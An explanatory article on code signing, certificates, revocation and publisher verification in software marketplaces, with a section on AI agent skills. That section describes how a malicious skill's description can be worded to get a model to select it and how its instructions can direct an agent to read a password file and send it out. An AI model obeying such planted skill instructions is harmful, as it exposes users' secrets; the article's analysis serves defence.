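# Code signing and publisher verification in software marketplaces, and their use for AI agent skills

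## Software marketplaces, agent skills and what a signature is

Code signing attaches a cryptographic value, called a signature, to a piece of software so that the computer installing it can detect any change since the signer released it. Publisher verification is a separate process in which the marketplace distributing the software checks who its publisher is, or at least that the publisher controls a particular account or web domain. The publisher is the person or organisation under whose name a release appears.

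A software marketplace is any service through which people find and install software that others have published. Apple's App Store is one, and so is npm, the registry from which JavaScript programmers download packages. The newest marketplaces offer agent skills, which are folders of instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads to do a task. In all of these marketplaces, users run code from strangers, and several parties have handled that code before it reaches them.

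### The path of a release

An invented publisher, Example Tools, makes a small document converter. A programmer writes the source code and stores it in a repository, a shared folder that keeps every earlier version. A build system, often a rented server, turns the source code into the package that users install. Someone at Example Tools, or an automated job, logs in to the marketplace and uploads the package. The marketplace stores the package and lists it under a name. Other servers, called mirrors, may keep copies to speed up downloads. When a user picks the name, an installer fetches the package and puts it on the user's computer.

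This can go wrong in five places, and *Supply chain threats* gives a known case of each. It is an overview from Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework for securing software releases.

The publisher may be dishonest from the start. The makers of SpySheriff offered it as anti-spyware, and the program was itself malicious.

An honest publisher may lose control of an account or a key. In the case of Codecov, a software-testing tool, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage from which users downloaded directly. Another attacker intervened at an earlier stage, breaking into the server that held the source code of the PHP programming language and inserting two malicious changes. The SushiSwap case falls between dishonesty and theft, since a contractor with genuine access to the repository added a change that redirected cryptocurrency to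 himself.

An attacker may alter software while it is being built. At SolarWinds, attackers compromised the build platform and planted a program that injected malicious behaviour during each build, so reviewing only the source code would not have revealed the attack.

Someone may alter the copy that the marketplace or a mirror distributes. SLSA cites a demonstration in which a researcher ran mirrors for several popular package registries and could have used them to serve malicious packages.

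The user may also pick the wrong name. An attacker uploaded a malicious package with a name similar to that of Browserify, a popular JavaScript tool, without altering Browserify itself.

Most software also uses other packages, called dependencies, and each of those was distributed along the same path, with the same five weak points. In the event-stream case, an attacker who controlled an innocuous dependency published a malicious version of it without a matching change in its source code.

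### Digests, keys, signatures and certificates

A digest is a short fixed-length value that a hash function computes from data. Changing even a single character of the data changes the digest, so two people can compare a few dozen characters instead of two large files. This works only while nobody can produce two different files with the same digest. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* describes an attack on SHA-1, an old hash function, in which an attacker constructs a harmless file and a malicious one with the same digest, gets the harmless file through review, and then submits the malicious one. SLSA's remedy is a stronger hash function such as SHA-256.

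A digest is also weak because anyone who can replace a package on a download page can usually replace the digest printed beside it.

Signatures deal with that problem. A key pair is two mathematically linked values: a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. A signature is a value that the owner computes from some data using the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the data, but cannot make a new one. An attacker who swaps the package on a mirror therefore cannot produce a matching signature without the private key.

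A public key is only a long number, though, and doesn't identify its owner. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named person, organisation or account. A certificate authority checks identities and issues certificates, which it signs with its own key. That key must be verified too. The chain of checks ends at a trust anchor, a key or certificate that the checking program accepts without further proof, typically because the maker of the operating system or the installer built it in.

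### Unchanged, by whom, and safe

Before installing a release, a careful user wants to know whether the bytes are unchanged, who published them, and whether they are safe to run. These questions are easy to confuse, especially when a marketplace shows a "verified" badge.

If a signature check passes, the bytes are unchanged since somebody signed them with the matching private key.

A signature is evidence of who published a piece of software or an agent skill, but it isn't proof. It shows that the signer had the private key. Linking that key to a name requires a certificate or an entry in the marketplace's records, and the name is only as reliable as the identity check behind it. If someone steals the key, a valid signature may not come from the named publisher.

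A signature does not show whether code is safe to run. The mathematics of signing would not have prevented the makers of SpySheriff from signing it. A publisher with a known legal name is easier to ban or sue, which may deter some people, but that benefit comes from the identity check.

The five weak points sort themselves accordingly.

| What went wrong | Does checking the signature reveal it? |
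| --- | --- |
| Dishonest publisher | No. The publisher signs the malicious release. |
| Stolen account or key | Only if the thief has the marketplace login and not the signing key. |
| Altered build | No, if the publisher signs whatever the build system produces. |
| Altered copy in the marketplace or a mirror | Yes, if the installer checks and knows which key to expect. |
| Look-alike name | No. The look-alike can carry a valid signature from its own publisher. |

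A signature reliably detects one of the five threats and sometimes detects another. Signed records of how software was built can help detect altered builds. Dishonest publishers are harder to guard against. SLSA does not directly address that threat and offers no solution to it for closed-source software. Look-alike names are also mostly outside its scope.

### What an agent skill is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by using tools, such as those for reading files, running commands and fetching web pages. A skill gives the agent know-how for one kind of task. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), in which Anthropic explains the skill format it invented, uses a skill for PDF files as its example. Anthropic's model, Claude, already understood PDFs well but had limited ability to manipulate them, for instance to fill in a form.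 The skill is a folder containing a main instruction file (SKILL.md), two other documents (reference.md and forms.md), and a Python script that extracts the form fields from a PDF.

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a short header that must contain a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. The instructions follow the header in ordinary prose, with no format restrictions. Publishers may add folders for scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates.

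The header has four optional fields: licence, compatibility, pre-approved tools, and a catch-all named "metadata". The specification mentions an author's name and a version number only as examples of what a publisher might put in the metadata field, and anyone can type any company's name there. No field is reserved for a digest, a signature or a public key. Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, a blog note from the week the standard came out, called the specification "deliciously tiny" and heavily under-specified, citing the metadata field as one example.

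The loader is the part of the agent program that installs skills and puts their text before the model. It works in stages, mainly to save space in the model's context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once:

1. When a session starts, the loader shows the model the name and description of every installed skill. This costs about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill.
2. When the model judges that a skill fits the task, it receives the full text of SKILL.md. The recommended maximum is 5,000 tokens.
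3. The model opens the other files only as the instructions call for them. Claude would read forms.md when it has a form to fill in and otherwise leave it alone.

In most agents, the model chooses a skill in the middle step using its own judgment, with no keyword matching. It bases that judgment on a description written by the publisher. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker can therefore word a description to maximise the chance that the model selects the skill for valuable tasks.

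The Agent Skills project's guide for developers of agents lets a loader either keep a skill's instructions in memory from the start of the session or read them from disk each time the model activates the skill. Reading from disk picks up any changes to the file, which is convenient for someone editing a skill, but it also means that a signature check at installation may have covered different bytes from those the model later reads. By convention, a skill in the current project's folder overrides one of the same name that the user installed for all projects, so a newly downloaded project could replace the user's own "code-review" skill. The guide recommends logging a warning when names collide, and suggests loading a project's skills only if the user has marked its folder as trusted.

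Scripts in a skill run with the agent's permissions, which vary by product. According to Li and colleagues, a skill runs inside a sandbox (a walled-off environment) when a developer uses it through Anthropic's programming interface, but in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it runs with the full privileges of the user's account unless the user turns on the isolation modes that the company has since added. Griffiths (2026), in *Build once, run on any agent*, a guide on GitHub's blog, likewise notes that skills are reusable while tools and permissions remain specific to the host program. Support for the field that lists pre-approved tools also varies, so the field does not guarantee the same permissions in every product. Claude Code applies it when authorising tools, but according to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's own toolkit for building agents does not read it.

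The agent can run a script without reading it. In the PDF example, only the script's output reaches the model, which saves space but means the model can't see what else the script did. A skill can also do damage without a script, because its instructions can tell the agent to open a file of passwords and send the contents somewhere, and nothing in the format marks that text as less trustworthy than any other instruction. A signature on a skill would therefore have to cover SKILL.md and the reference documents as well as the code. Li and colleagues add that users approve a skill rather than a particular version of it, so the approval still applies if someone changes the text after installation.

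In 2025, Anthropic advised users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit any others thoroughly, starting with the contents of the bundled files. This advice is adequate for a company with a security team. Other users have to rely on knowing who published a skill, and the skill format provides no way to establish that.

### From launch to a million skills

Anthropic launched skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard on 18 December 2025. Willison noted that OpenAI was not among the adopters listed on the standard's homepage that week, but by 20 December OpenAI had added skills to the documentation for Codex, its coding agent.

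On 22 October 2026 Anthropic gave the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. It handed over the name, logo, web domain and GitHub account. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) is the source of the figures usually quoted for the format's reach, which are more than 70 agent platforms, including ChatGPT, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and VS Code, 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. The company proposed a first roadmap of versioned releases, a formal process for proposals, and security guidance for people who write and install skills, but it did not mention signatures.

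The counts of skills and installations come from a single marketplace, skills.sh, which the hosting company Vercel runs, and cover only seven months, according to Jones in *Agent Skills*, the foundation's announcement. *Vercel counts a million skills in seven months* (2026), an article at the directory APIs.io, relays the breakdown from Vercel's report, *State of agent skills*. The 375 most popular skills account for 62% of installations, an average of roughly 460,000 each. The top 1.2% account for 94%, and nearly half of the skills have exactly one installation. Vercel is reporting on its own registry, but if its figures are roughly right, a marketplace could cover most installations by verifying the publishers of a few hundred skills, though almost the entire catalogue would remain unchecked.

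Other counts are higher. SkillsMP, a directory that indexes public skill files on GitHub, listed 1,640,440 skills on 6 June 2026, according to *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026), a study of dependencies between skills. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct search of GitHub in July that found 3,797,117 SKILL.md files in 282,200 public repositories. Of those files, 50.5% were byte-for-byte copies of another file in the collection, leaving 1,877,981 distinct texts. Only 0.52% of records in the SkillsMP data were identical, so that directory probably leaves out most copies. The GitHub figure is a lower bound because the search covered only public repositories.

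This copying changes which of the five weak points matter most. Many skills are plain text that users get directly from the publisher's repository, with no build step for anyone to tamper with. The install command in Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory* names a repository and the account that owns it. Altered copies are a larger worry than for ordinary packages, because developers copy skill folders from one repository to another without formal review, and the format does not require a copied folder to record where it came from. Destefanis and colleagues leave to future research whether modified copies of popular skills add commands or network access that the originals lacked.

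## How a release is signed and verified

Signing and verifying a release takes five steps. In the usual notation, m is the release, H is a hash function, sk is the publisher's private (or secret) key and pk is the matching public key. Example Tools, the invented maker of a document converter, carries out the first three steps, and the user's installer carries out the last two.

1. Example Tools computes the digest of the release: d = H(m).
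2. It computes a signature from the digest and its private key: s = Sign(sk, d).
3. It ships m and s together.
4. The installer computes the digest again from the file that arrived.
5. The installer runs Verify(pk, d, s) on the new digest, and the result is either valid or invalid.

The installer has to compute the digest from the file it received. A digest copied from a download page describes the file that should have arrived, which may differ from the file the installer has.

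Here are the digests of a five-letter file and two slightly different versions of it, using the hash function SHA-256:

| File contents | SHA-256 digest |
| --- | --- |
| hello | `2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824` |
| Hello | `185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969` |
| hello, then a line break | `5891b5b522d5df086d0ff0b110fbd9d21bb4fc7163af34d08286a2e846f6be03` |

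The letters h and H differ by a single bit, but the digests of "hello" and "Hello" match in only 3 of their 64 character positions, about as many as two random digests would. People can add a line break by accident, and most editors don't show it. It is still a byte, so a tool that adds one after signing makes the signature invalid.

The arithmetic inside Sign and Verify depends on the scheme. In RSA, one of the oldest, a toy public key might be the pair of numbers 33 and 3, with 7 as the private key. Suppose the digest is 4. To sign it, Example Tools raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check the signature, the installer raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the digest. If someone had altered the file so that its digest was 5, the installer would still get 4 from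 the signature and reject the file.

Anyone who can split 33 into 3 × 11 can work out that the private key is 7. Real keys therefore use numbers too long to split in practice. According to Google's *Use Play App Signing*, the RSA keys that Google generates for Android apps are 4,096 bits long, or more than 1,200 decimal digits. Real schemes also pad the digest before signing it.

Verification can fail because of an attack, a damaged download or the wrong public key, and the result doesn't show which. A valid result gives no protection if the attacker also supplied the public key, since anyone can make a key pair and sign a malicious file with it. The key therefore has to reach the user by a safer route than the download. Debian, a free operating system built on Linux, installs its key along with the system. Debian Wiki's *All about secure apt*, a guide for administrators, says that checking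 signatures "just pushes things up a level", from worrying about the package to worrying about the key.

### Embedded and detached signatures

A publisher can put the signature inside the release or in a separate file, called a detached signature. Debian has long used detached signatures, and a file called Release.gpg holds the signature for the Release file beside it. Windows can also keep signatures apart from programs, in catalog files that each cover one or more other files. A detached signature leaves the original file unchanged, so it can cover any type of file, including plain text, but somebody has to keep the two files together.

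An embedded signature is stored in the release file itself, so Windows can still check an installer that someone has copied onto a memory stick. Authenticode, Microsoft's format for signing Windows programs, usually embeds the signature. Android packages, which are ZIP archives, hold their signatures in a block just before the archive's table of contents.

A signature embedded in a file cannot cover itself, because writing it into the file changes the file. The signer and the checker therefore have to agree on which bytes to skip. Microsoft's *Understanding PE signatures* lists what Authenticode leaves out of a program's digest: mainly the file's checksum, which changes on signing, and the area that holds the signature. If the checker skipped one byte more or less than the signer had, valid releases would fail verification. If both skip too much, an attacker can change the extra skipped bytes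 without invalidating the signature.

Something similar happened with a small set of Windows installers. According to Microsoft's *MS13-098* (2013), the post that announced a fix, the developer wanted to sign an installer once and then produce many versions that each downloaded a different program. So the developer stored the download address in the signature area, where changing it would not affect the digest. Someone then changed the address to point to another program. The installer's signature stayed valid, and the installer downloaded and ran the substitute without checking it.

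The flaw is known as CVE-2013-3900. Data added this way can't run on its own, but it becomes dangerous when a program trusts it because the rest of the file has a valid signature. The developer could have avoided the problem by storing the address in a part of the program that the digest covers.

Microsoft's fix was a stricter check that treats a program as unsigned if there is stray data after the signature. Microsoft planned to turn the check on for everyone on 10 June 2014 but later dropped the plan. In NVD's *CVE-2013-3900* (2013), the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, Microsoft states that the check remains optional, even on Windows 10 and 11. CIRCL's *CVE-2013-3900* (2022), a record in a Luxembourg vulnerability database, shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has listed the flaw since January 2022 as one that attackers exploit.

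The retreat was probably for compatibility, since legitimate software also stores data in parts of a file that the signature doesn't cover. In 2016 Kevin Jones noticed that Google Chrome's signed installer differed slightly with every download. *Cheating Authenticode, Redux* (Eric, 2016) traced the difference to an extra certificate in the signature area, named "Dummy Certificate", which held data specific to that download. Microsoft's own Edge installers used the same technique. The stricter check would probably not detect it, because the check looks for data after the signature structure and the dummy certificate is inside that structure.

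Android's check follows a stricter order. According to the Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v3*, the phone first confirms that nothing follows the end of the archive. It then verifies the signature over a small block of signed data before interpreting the block's contents, which include the digest it will compare with the package. This order matters because a malformed file can compromise code that reads it before verifying it, even if the cryptography is sound.

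### Author, marketplace or distribution

Verification works the same way no matter who holds the private key, but what a user can conclude from a valid result depends heavily on who holds it.

With Authenticode, the author signs the software. A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since someone with the author's key signed it, wherever the user downloaded it from. Author signing has mostly fallen out of use in the registries that programmers use. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, reports that PyPI, the main registry for Python, stopped accepting authors' PGP signatures in 2023. RubyGems, the registry for Ruby, still supports author signing, but its own guide describes this as rarely used, and the installer checks the signatures only when the user requests it.

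npm, the JavaScript registry, signs packages itself after authors upload them. npm's *About registry signatures* gives the purpose as protection against an attacker who controls a mirror or proxy and alters packages on their way to the user. So a user may conclude that the package matches what npm published. The signature is no evidence that npm left the upload alone, as an older post on the npm blog concedes: "You still have to trust us."

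A registry's signature is not evidence that the right person uploaded the release. Programs that upload releases usually authenticate with a token, which is a long password stored on a developer's machine or a build server. Nesbitt points out that if a thief uploads a release with a stolen token, the registry signs it just as it would a genuine one.

A signature check can miss a hijacked publisher account, as the attack on axios, a popular JavaScript package for making web requests, shows. On 31 March 2026 an attacker took over the npm account of one of its main maintainers and published malicious versions. They stayed available for about three hours, according to Datadog Security Labs, and 174,000 other npm packages depended on axios. Since npm signs the packages it publishes, the malicious versions would have passed a signature check. One sign of the attack was that the attacker uploaded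 them directly from the hijacked account, whereas the project's automated workflow had published the legitimate version 1.14.0.

Debian goes further than npm and builds the software as well as signing it. Debian is a distribution, meaning a project that gathers thousands of programs, builds them and ships them as one system. Each package has a maintainer, who is often not the program's original author. A new version passes through these steps:

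1. The maintainer signs the upload. Debian accepts it only if the key is in its list of maintainers' keys, and other maintainers have vouched for each of those keys after checking who holds it.
2. Debian builds the program from the uploaded source code on its own machines.
3. Debian removes the maintainer's signature and adds the finished package's digest to a file called Packages.
4. It puts the digest of every Packages file into the Release file, and signs that one file with the archive key.

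A single signature thus covers every package in the release. On the user's computer, the installer, APT, checks the signature on Release, uses Release to check Packages, and uses Packages to check the download. Before Debian adopted signing in 2005, APT compared these digests but could not check the Release file itself, so an attacker who controlled a mirror could have replaced Release, Packages and the downloads with versions whose digests matched.

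A Debian user can conclude that Debian built the package from source code uploaded by a vetted maintainer. This is the strongest conclusion any of the three arrangements supports, but Debian's arrangement is also the hardest to run, because somebody has to vet the maintainers and operate the build machines, whereas npm accepts uploads from anyone with an account. According to the APT manual, trusting a Debian archive still means trusting the people who run it, and the scheme fails if an attacker breaks into the signing server or steals the archive key.

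Users can also weaken the arrangement by adding another archive. APT will then accept anything signed with the new archive's key, and the archive's owner may follow none of Debian's procedures.

### Android and the same key as last time

Signing an Android app does not require a verified name. Developers make their own certificates, and Android does not check them with a certificate authority, according to the Android Open Source Project. When an update arrives, the phone compares its certificate with that of the installed app and installs the update only if the two match, as Google's *Sign your app* explains. A developer who signs with an unrelated key has to give the app a new package name (the identifier Android uses to tell apps apart), and users then get a separate app.

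So if a user has Example Tools' converter installed, nobody else can replace it with an "update" without the converter's key, even from a different app store. The rule doesn't help with the first installation. If a user installs a counterfeit first, the phone will accept the counterfeiter's updates and reject the real ones.

Continuity also makes losing a key a problem. Google recommends that a key be valid for at least 25 years, so that it can last the life of the app. In the past, a developer who lost the key could not update the app, and a thief who had it could replace the app with a malicious version. Google (2017) wrote that the only remedy was to publish a new app under a new package name and ask every user to install it.

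Android 9 introduced key rotation, which lets a developer change the key that signs an app. The old key signs a certificate for the new one, and the update includes that certificate. After two changes, the update contains a chain in which key A has signed the certificate for key B, and B has signed the certificate for key C. A phone that has the version signed with A can check the chain and accept an update signed with C. Developers can use rotation to move to a stronger key, or to replace one they fear a thief has copied. A developer who has lost the old key can't use rotation, because only the old key can sign the new key's certificate.

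Key rotation protects older phones less. Under a later version of the scheme, phones with Android 13 or newer check updates against the new key, while earlier ones use the original, according to Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v3.1*. Someone who stole the original key could therefore still sign an update that an older phone's operating system would accept. Google Play Protect, a separate security service, checks for the new key on Android 7 to 12, but users can turn it off.

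Android 17 uses key rotation to prepare for quantum computers, which might one day break RSA. An app can carry two signatures, one from a conventional key and one from a newer, quantum-resistant key, and the phone requires both to be valid. The package still includes a separate conventional signature for older phones, so an attacker might delete the new pair to make a newer phone fall back on the old signature. The Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v3.2* describes a defense against this. The old signature covers a note that the new pair must be present, and a phone with Android 17 refuses the package if the pair is missing.

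### When Google holds the key

For most newer apps on Google Play, Google, rather than the developer, holds the key used to make the signature that phones check. Google began offering to keep this key in 2017 and has required this for apps created since August 2021. The developer signs each upload with a separate upload key. Google uses that signature to confirm where the upload came from, then signs the packages for users' phones with the app's own key.

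A developer who loses the upload key, or suspects that someone has stolen it, can ask Google to register a new one. Users notice nothing because the app's own key hasn't changed.

It also changes what a matching signature means. When developers held their own keys, it meant that the update came from the same key holder as the installed version. Now it means that Google accepted the upload as an update to that app. Someone who took over both the developer's Play account and the upload key could get a malicious update signed, much as someone who steals an npm token can. Google could also sign a changed version without the developer's involvement.

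Google already changes what developers upload, with their agreement. It builds the final packages from a bundle the developer supplies, and can add protection code or translations made by its Gemini models. Its role is similar to Debian's, except that Debian starts from source code. Developers can still choose the signing key and give Google a copy, which lets them sign the same app for other stores.

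Letting Google hold the signing key is reasonable for most developers, who are more likely than Google to lose a key or let someone copy it. However, a very large number of apps now depend on one company's signing system.

### SolarWinds: a valid signature on a compromised build

All these arrangements work only if the release was sound when its publisher computed the digest. In 2020 this was not true of some releases of SolarWinds' Orion software, which many large companies and US government agencies used to manage their networks.

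SolarWinds says the attackers were inside its systems by 4 September 2019 (Krebs on Security, 2021). By October they were testing whether they could add code to Orion unnoticed, at first adding only empty sections, according to Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack*.

CrowdStrike, one of the security firms that investigated, describes in *SUNSPOT* how the attackers' program on the build server worked. The program waited for a build of Orion to start, replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, and restored the original when the build ended. A failed build would have led SolarWinds' developers to look for the cause, so the attackers took precautions. For example, before replacing the file, the program compared its digest with an expected value to make sure the substitute would fit.

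SolarWinds then signed the result as usual. The compromised file carried the company's genuine signature, dated 24 March 2020, according to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), which made the attack public that December. Signed updates containing the backdoor appeared on SolarWinds' website between March and May. Customers included government bodies and companies in North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, though the attackers seem to have used further malware against only a few hundred of them, according to SecurityWeek.

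The file m was already malicious when SolarWinds computed its hash H(m). Sign and Verify both worked correctly, and a customer who checked the signature would have confirmed that the file was exactly what SolarWinds had released. The signature also helped the attackers because, in Microsoft's judgment, it made the file less conspicuous and better able to perform privileged actions.

Having a distribution build the software would not have removed the risk. An attacker inside one of Debian's build machines could swap a file in the same way, and the archive key's signature would cover the altered version. A second build on an unconnected machine would have been more likely to expose the change, because the source code that SolarWinds' developers kept was clean. Comparing the two builds only works if the same source produces identical files each time, or at least differences that someone can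 explain.

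## Certificates and private keys: issue, theft, revocation and replacement

SolarWinds itself signed the attackers' backdoor, so they did not need the company's private key. Other attackers steal the key, or trick a certificate authority into issuing them a certificate in someone else's name. They can then sign malware whenever they like, and the signature looks genuine until someone revokes the certificate.

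### From the trust anchor to the publisher

A certificate authority has keys at two or more levels. The top one is its root key, and the matching root certificate is the trust anchor. The authority uses the root key to sign certificates for subordinate authorities, and those sign the certificates of publishers. An installer checking a release from Example Tools works up the chain:

1. It checks the signature on the release with the public key in Example Tools' certificate.
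2. It checks the signature on that certificate with the subordinate authority's public key.
3. It checks the subordinate authority's certificate with the root's public key.
4. It looks for the root certificate among the computer's trust anchors.

At each level the installer must also check that the certificate was in date, has not been revoked, and permits this use. Example Tools' certificate permits signing code but not issuing further certificates, because otherwise any publisher could act as a certificate authority.

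Most of these rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and software makers agree on common standards. Its *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026) forbid an authority to sign publishers' certificates with its root key, and require an authorised person to give a direct command whenever the root issues a certificate. The root key can therefore stay offline nearly all the time. If a subordinate's key leaks, the authority can revoke that subordinate's certificate without every operating system having to replace a trust anchor.

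Certificate authorities keep their private keys in tamper-resistant hardware, but can expose them by mistake when moving them. In November 2026, eMudhra revoked eight subordinate authorities that it had earlier declared unaffected by a key compromise, according to The Hacker News' *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (2026). A script had exposed their private keys in a computer's ordinary memory during a transfer between hardware devices.

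### Hardware keys and shorter certificates

Since 1 June 2023, publishers' keys have also had to be created, kept and used inside a certified hardware device. This can be a USB token, a cloud provider's hardware or hardware run by a signing service that holds the key for the publisher. The device receives a digest and returns a signature but never releases the key, so someone who copies the publisher's hard disk no longer gets the key.

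An intruder who controls a computer that is allowed to use the device can still send it malware to sign, which makes the signing server a good target. The Hacker News' *BO Team Exploits Log4Shell in VMware vCenter, Compromises Russian Firm's Code-Signing Server* (2026) reports that a group called BO Team broke into a Russian developer's build and signing servers in November 2026. Nobody has confirmed a malicious release.

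CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025), which two Microsoft employees proposed, cut the maximum life of a certificate from 39 months to 460 days, starting with those issued on 1 March 2026. If nobody notices that a key has been stolen, the thief can now sign with it for at most about 15 months, rather than up to 39. The change does less to keep the name in the certificate accurate, because an authority may reuse an ordinary identity check for up to 825 days, so a renewed certificate can rely on the same check as the previous one.

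### Trusted timestamps

Without further evidence, a signature would stop being useful when the certificate expired. An installer in 2029 can't tell from the signature alone whether Example Tools made it in 2026, when the certificate was valid, or whether someone made it last week with an old key. A trusted timestamp settles this:

1. Example Tools signs the release.
2. It sends a digest of the signature to a timestamp authority.
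3. The timestamp authority adds the current time, signs the digest and time together, and sends the result back.
4. Example Tools attaches this timestamp to the release.

An installer can accept a timestamped release years later, because the timestamp shows that the signature existed while the certificate was valid. Each certificate authority that issues code-signing certificates must run a timestamp service and synchronise its clock with an official time source at least once a day. A timestamp certificate can last for 135 months, but the authority may use its private key for only the first 15 and must remove the key from the signing hardware within 18. After that, a thief should not be able to steal the key and use it to backdate signatures.

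A timestamp authority receives only a digest, so it will timestamp malware like any other file. Timestamps also extend the life of malicious signatures. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that signed malware can keep passing signature checks indefinitely if nobody revokes the certificate, even after it expires.

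### A key stolen in June

One certificate usually covers many releases, so revoking it outright would disable all of them. The certificate authority therefore attaches a date to the revocation. Software timestamped before that date stays valid, but software with a later timestamp or no timestamp is invalid.

Suppose that Example Tools has a certificate that runs from 2 March 2026 to 1 June 2027, and that the following happens in 2026:

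- **20 April:** Example Tools signs version 1.0 of its converter.
- **10 June:** An intruder breaks into the signing computer and gains the use of the key.
- **25 June:** The intruder signs a first piece of malware.
- **15 July:** Example Tools, unaware of the break-in, signs version 1.1.
- **20 August:** The intruder signs a second piece of malware.
- **14 September:** Example Tools finds out and asks for revocation.

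All four files have timestamps. Whether they survive depends on the revocation date that the authority picks:

| File | 2 March (issue) | 10 June (theft) | 1 July (a wrong guess) | 14 September (discovery) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | Rejected | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| First malware | Rejected | Rejected | Valid | Valid |
| Version 1.1 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Valid |
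| Second malware | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Valid |

Setting the revocation to take effect on the day it is made is the worst choice for users, because both pieces of malware stay valid. Backdating it to the day of issue blocks all the malware but also disables version 1.0, which was never suspect. The date of the theft is the best choice, although it also disables version 1.1. No date would block all the malware and keep version 1.1 valid, because honest and malicious signing overlapped. Example Tools has to get a new key and certificate, sign version 1.1 again, and get the new copy to its users.

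The date of the theft is often unknown. If the company's logs go back only to 1 July, investigators might date the theft to then, and the signature on the first malware would remain valid for years after the certificate expires in 2027.

Under the forum's rules, the revocation date should be the earliest suspected date of compromise, and the certificate authority may backdate it. The authority must revoke within 24 hours of obtaining evidence that someone has compromised a key, which leaves little time to work out when the compromise happened. It may delay revocation at the request of an operating-system maker if immediate revocation would do widespread harm.

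A revocation also takes time to reach users' computers. An authority has to publish a new revocation list for code-signing certificates only once every seven days, and a list can remain current for ten. A computer that fetched its list just before 14 September could go on accepting the malware for more than a week, even if the revocation date was perfectly chosen.

### How often this goes wrong

Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and was discovered in 2010, is the famous early case of key theft. Its makers signed parts of it with private keys stolen from two hardware companies in Taiwan, so Windows treated those parts as the companies' own drivers. For some years it was unclear whether ordinary criminals did the same on any scale. Researchers at the University of Maryland and their collaborators investigated this in three studies.

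In *Certified Malware* (2017), Kim, Kwon and Dumitras studied signed malware beyond a few well-known attacks, partly because antivirus programs often skip files that have signatures. They examined 111 abused certificates and sorted them by how the abuse had come about. The causes included publishers who had protected their keys badly and authorities that had issued certificates to the wrong people. Two thirds of the compromised certificates had not been revoked, according to the slides for *The Broken Shield*, the group's next study. With so few certificates, *Certified Malware* was closer to a collection of cases than a survey, and Zhao and colleagues note that later work found ways for attackers to defeat its sorting method.

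In *The Broken Shield*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) investigated why so many bad certificates stayed in use. They combined seven datasets, including the largest collection of code-signing certificates then assembled, and found problems at every stage of revocation, from discovering a bad certificate to informing the user's computer. Compromised certificates were hard to discover, and authorities revoked them late. Some authorities also set the wrong revocation date, so signed malware remained valid after the revocation, as in the July column above. Some computers never received the revocation information and continued to trust revoked certificates.

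Kozák, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *Issued for Abuse*, investigated four leading black-market vendors of certificates for signing Windows programs and compared their offerings with certificates found on malware. The evidence suggested a stable market that had become the main source of certificates for malware authors. Part of the demand came from criminals who wanted to avoid the warnings that Windows shows for unfamiliar programs. Keeping keys in hardware does little to stop this trade, because buyers get newly issued certificates and nobody has to steal a key from an honest publisher.

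Zhao and colleagues have since repeated the study on a far larger scale, with 3,216,113 signed malicious Windows files and 43,286 certificates. About 40% of the files had malformed signatures or signatures copied from other software, neither of which Windows accepts. Another 1.9 million files had certificates from publicly trusted authorities, though 88% of these were unwanted programs such as adware, which are less harmful than malware proper.

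For most of the publicly trusted certificates, they could not establish how the abuser had obtained them. They did so for 602 out of 23,252:

| How the abuser obtained the certificate | Certificates | Malicious files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stole a publisher's private key | 284 | 21,991 |
| Used the identity of a real person or company | 193 | 3,070 |
| Invented an identity | 125 | 1,480 |

Identity fraud accounts for slightly more certificates than key theft, 318 against 284, but stolen keys signed nearly five times as many files. The sample is small and may not be typical, since some kinds of abuse are easier to recognise than others. Still, it suggests that better key protection would have no effect on about half of the abused certificates.

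Certificate authorities had revoked only 17.56% of the certificates used to sign malware. They could no longer revoke some of the others because the certificates they needed to sign revocation notices had become invalid. Zhao and colleagues call certificates that can no longer be revoked "ghost certificates".

Some abusers also prepare for revocation by collecting several certificates under the same or a slightly altered name. An authority is not supposed to issue a new certificate to anyone it knows to have deliberately signed malware, but a lookalike name can get past its records. Zhao and colleagues found 3,484 such groups of certificates, and 315 cases in which malware had used this method to evade revocation checks. The authorities revoked the certificates involved after the researchers reported them.

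### Signing as a criminal service

By 2025 criminals could send their malware to a group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest and get it back signed, without having to buy a certificate. According to Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026), the group charged between $5,000 and $9,000, and customers who paid more moved up the queue.

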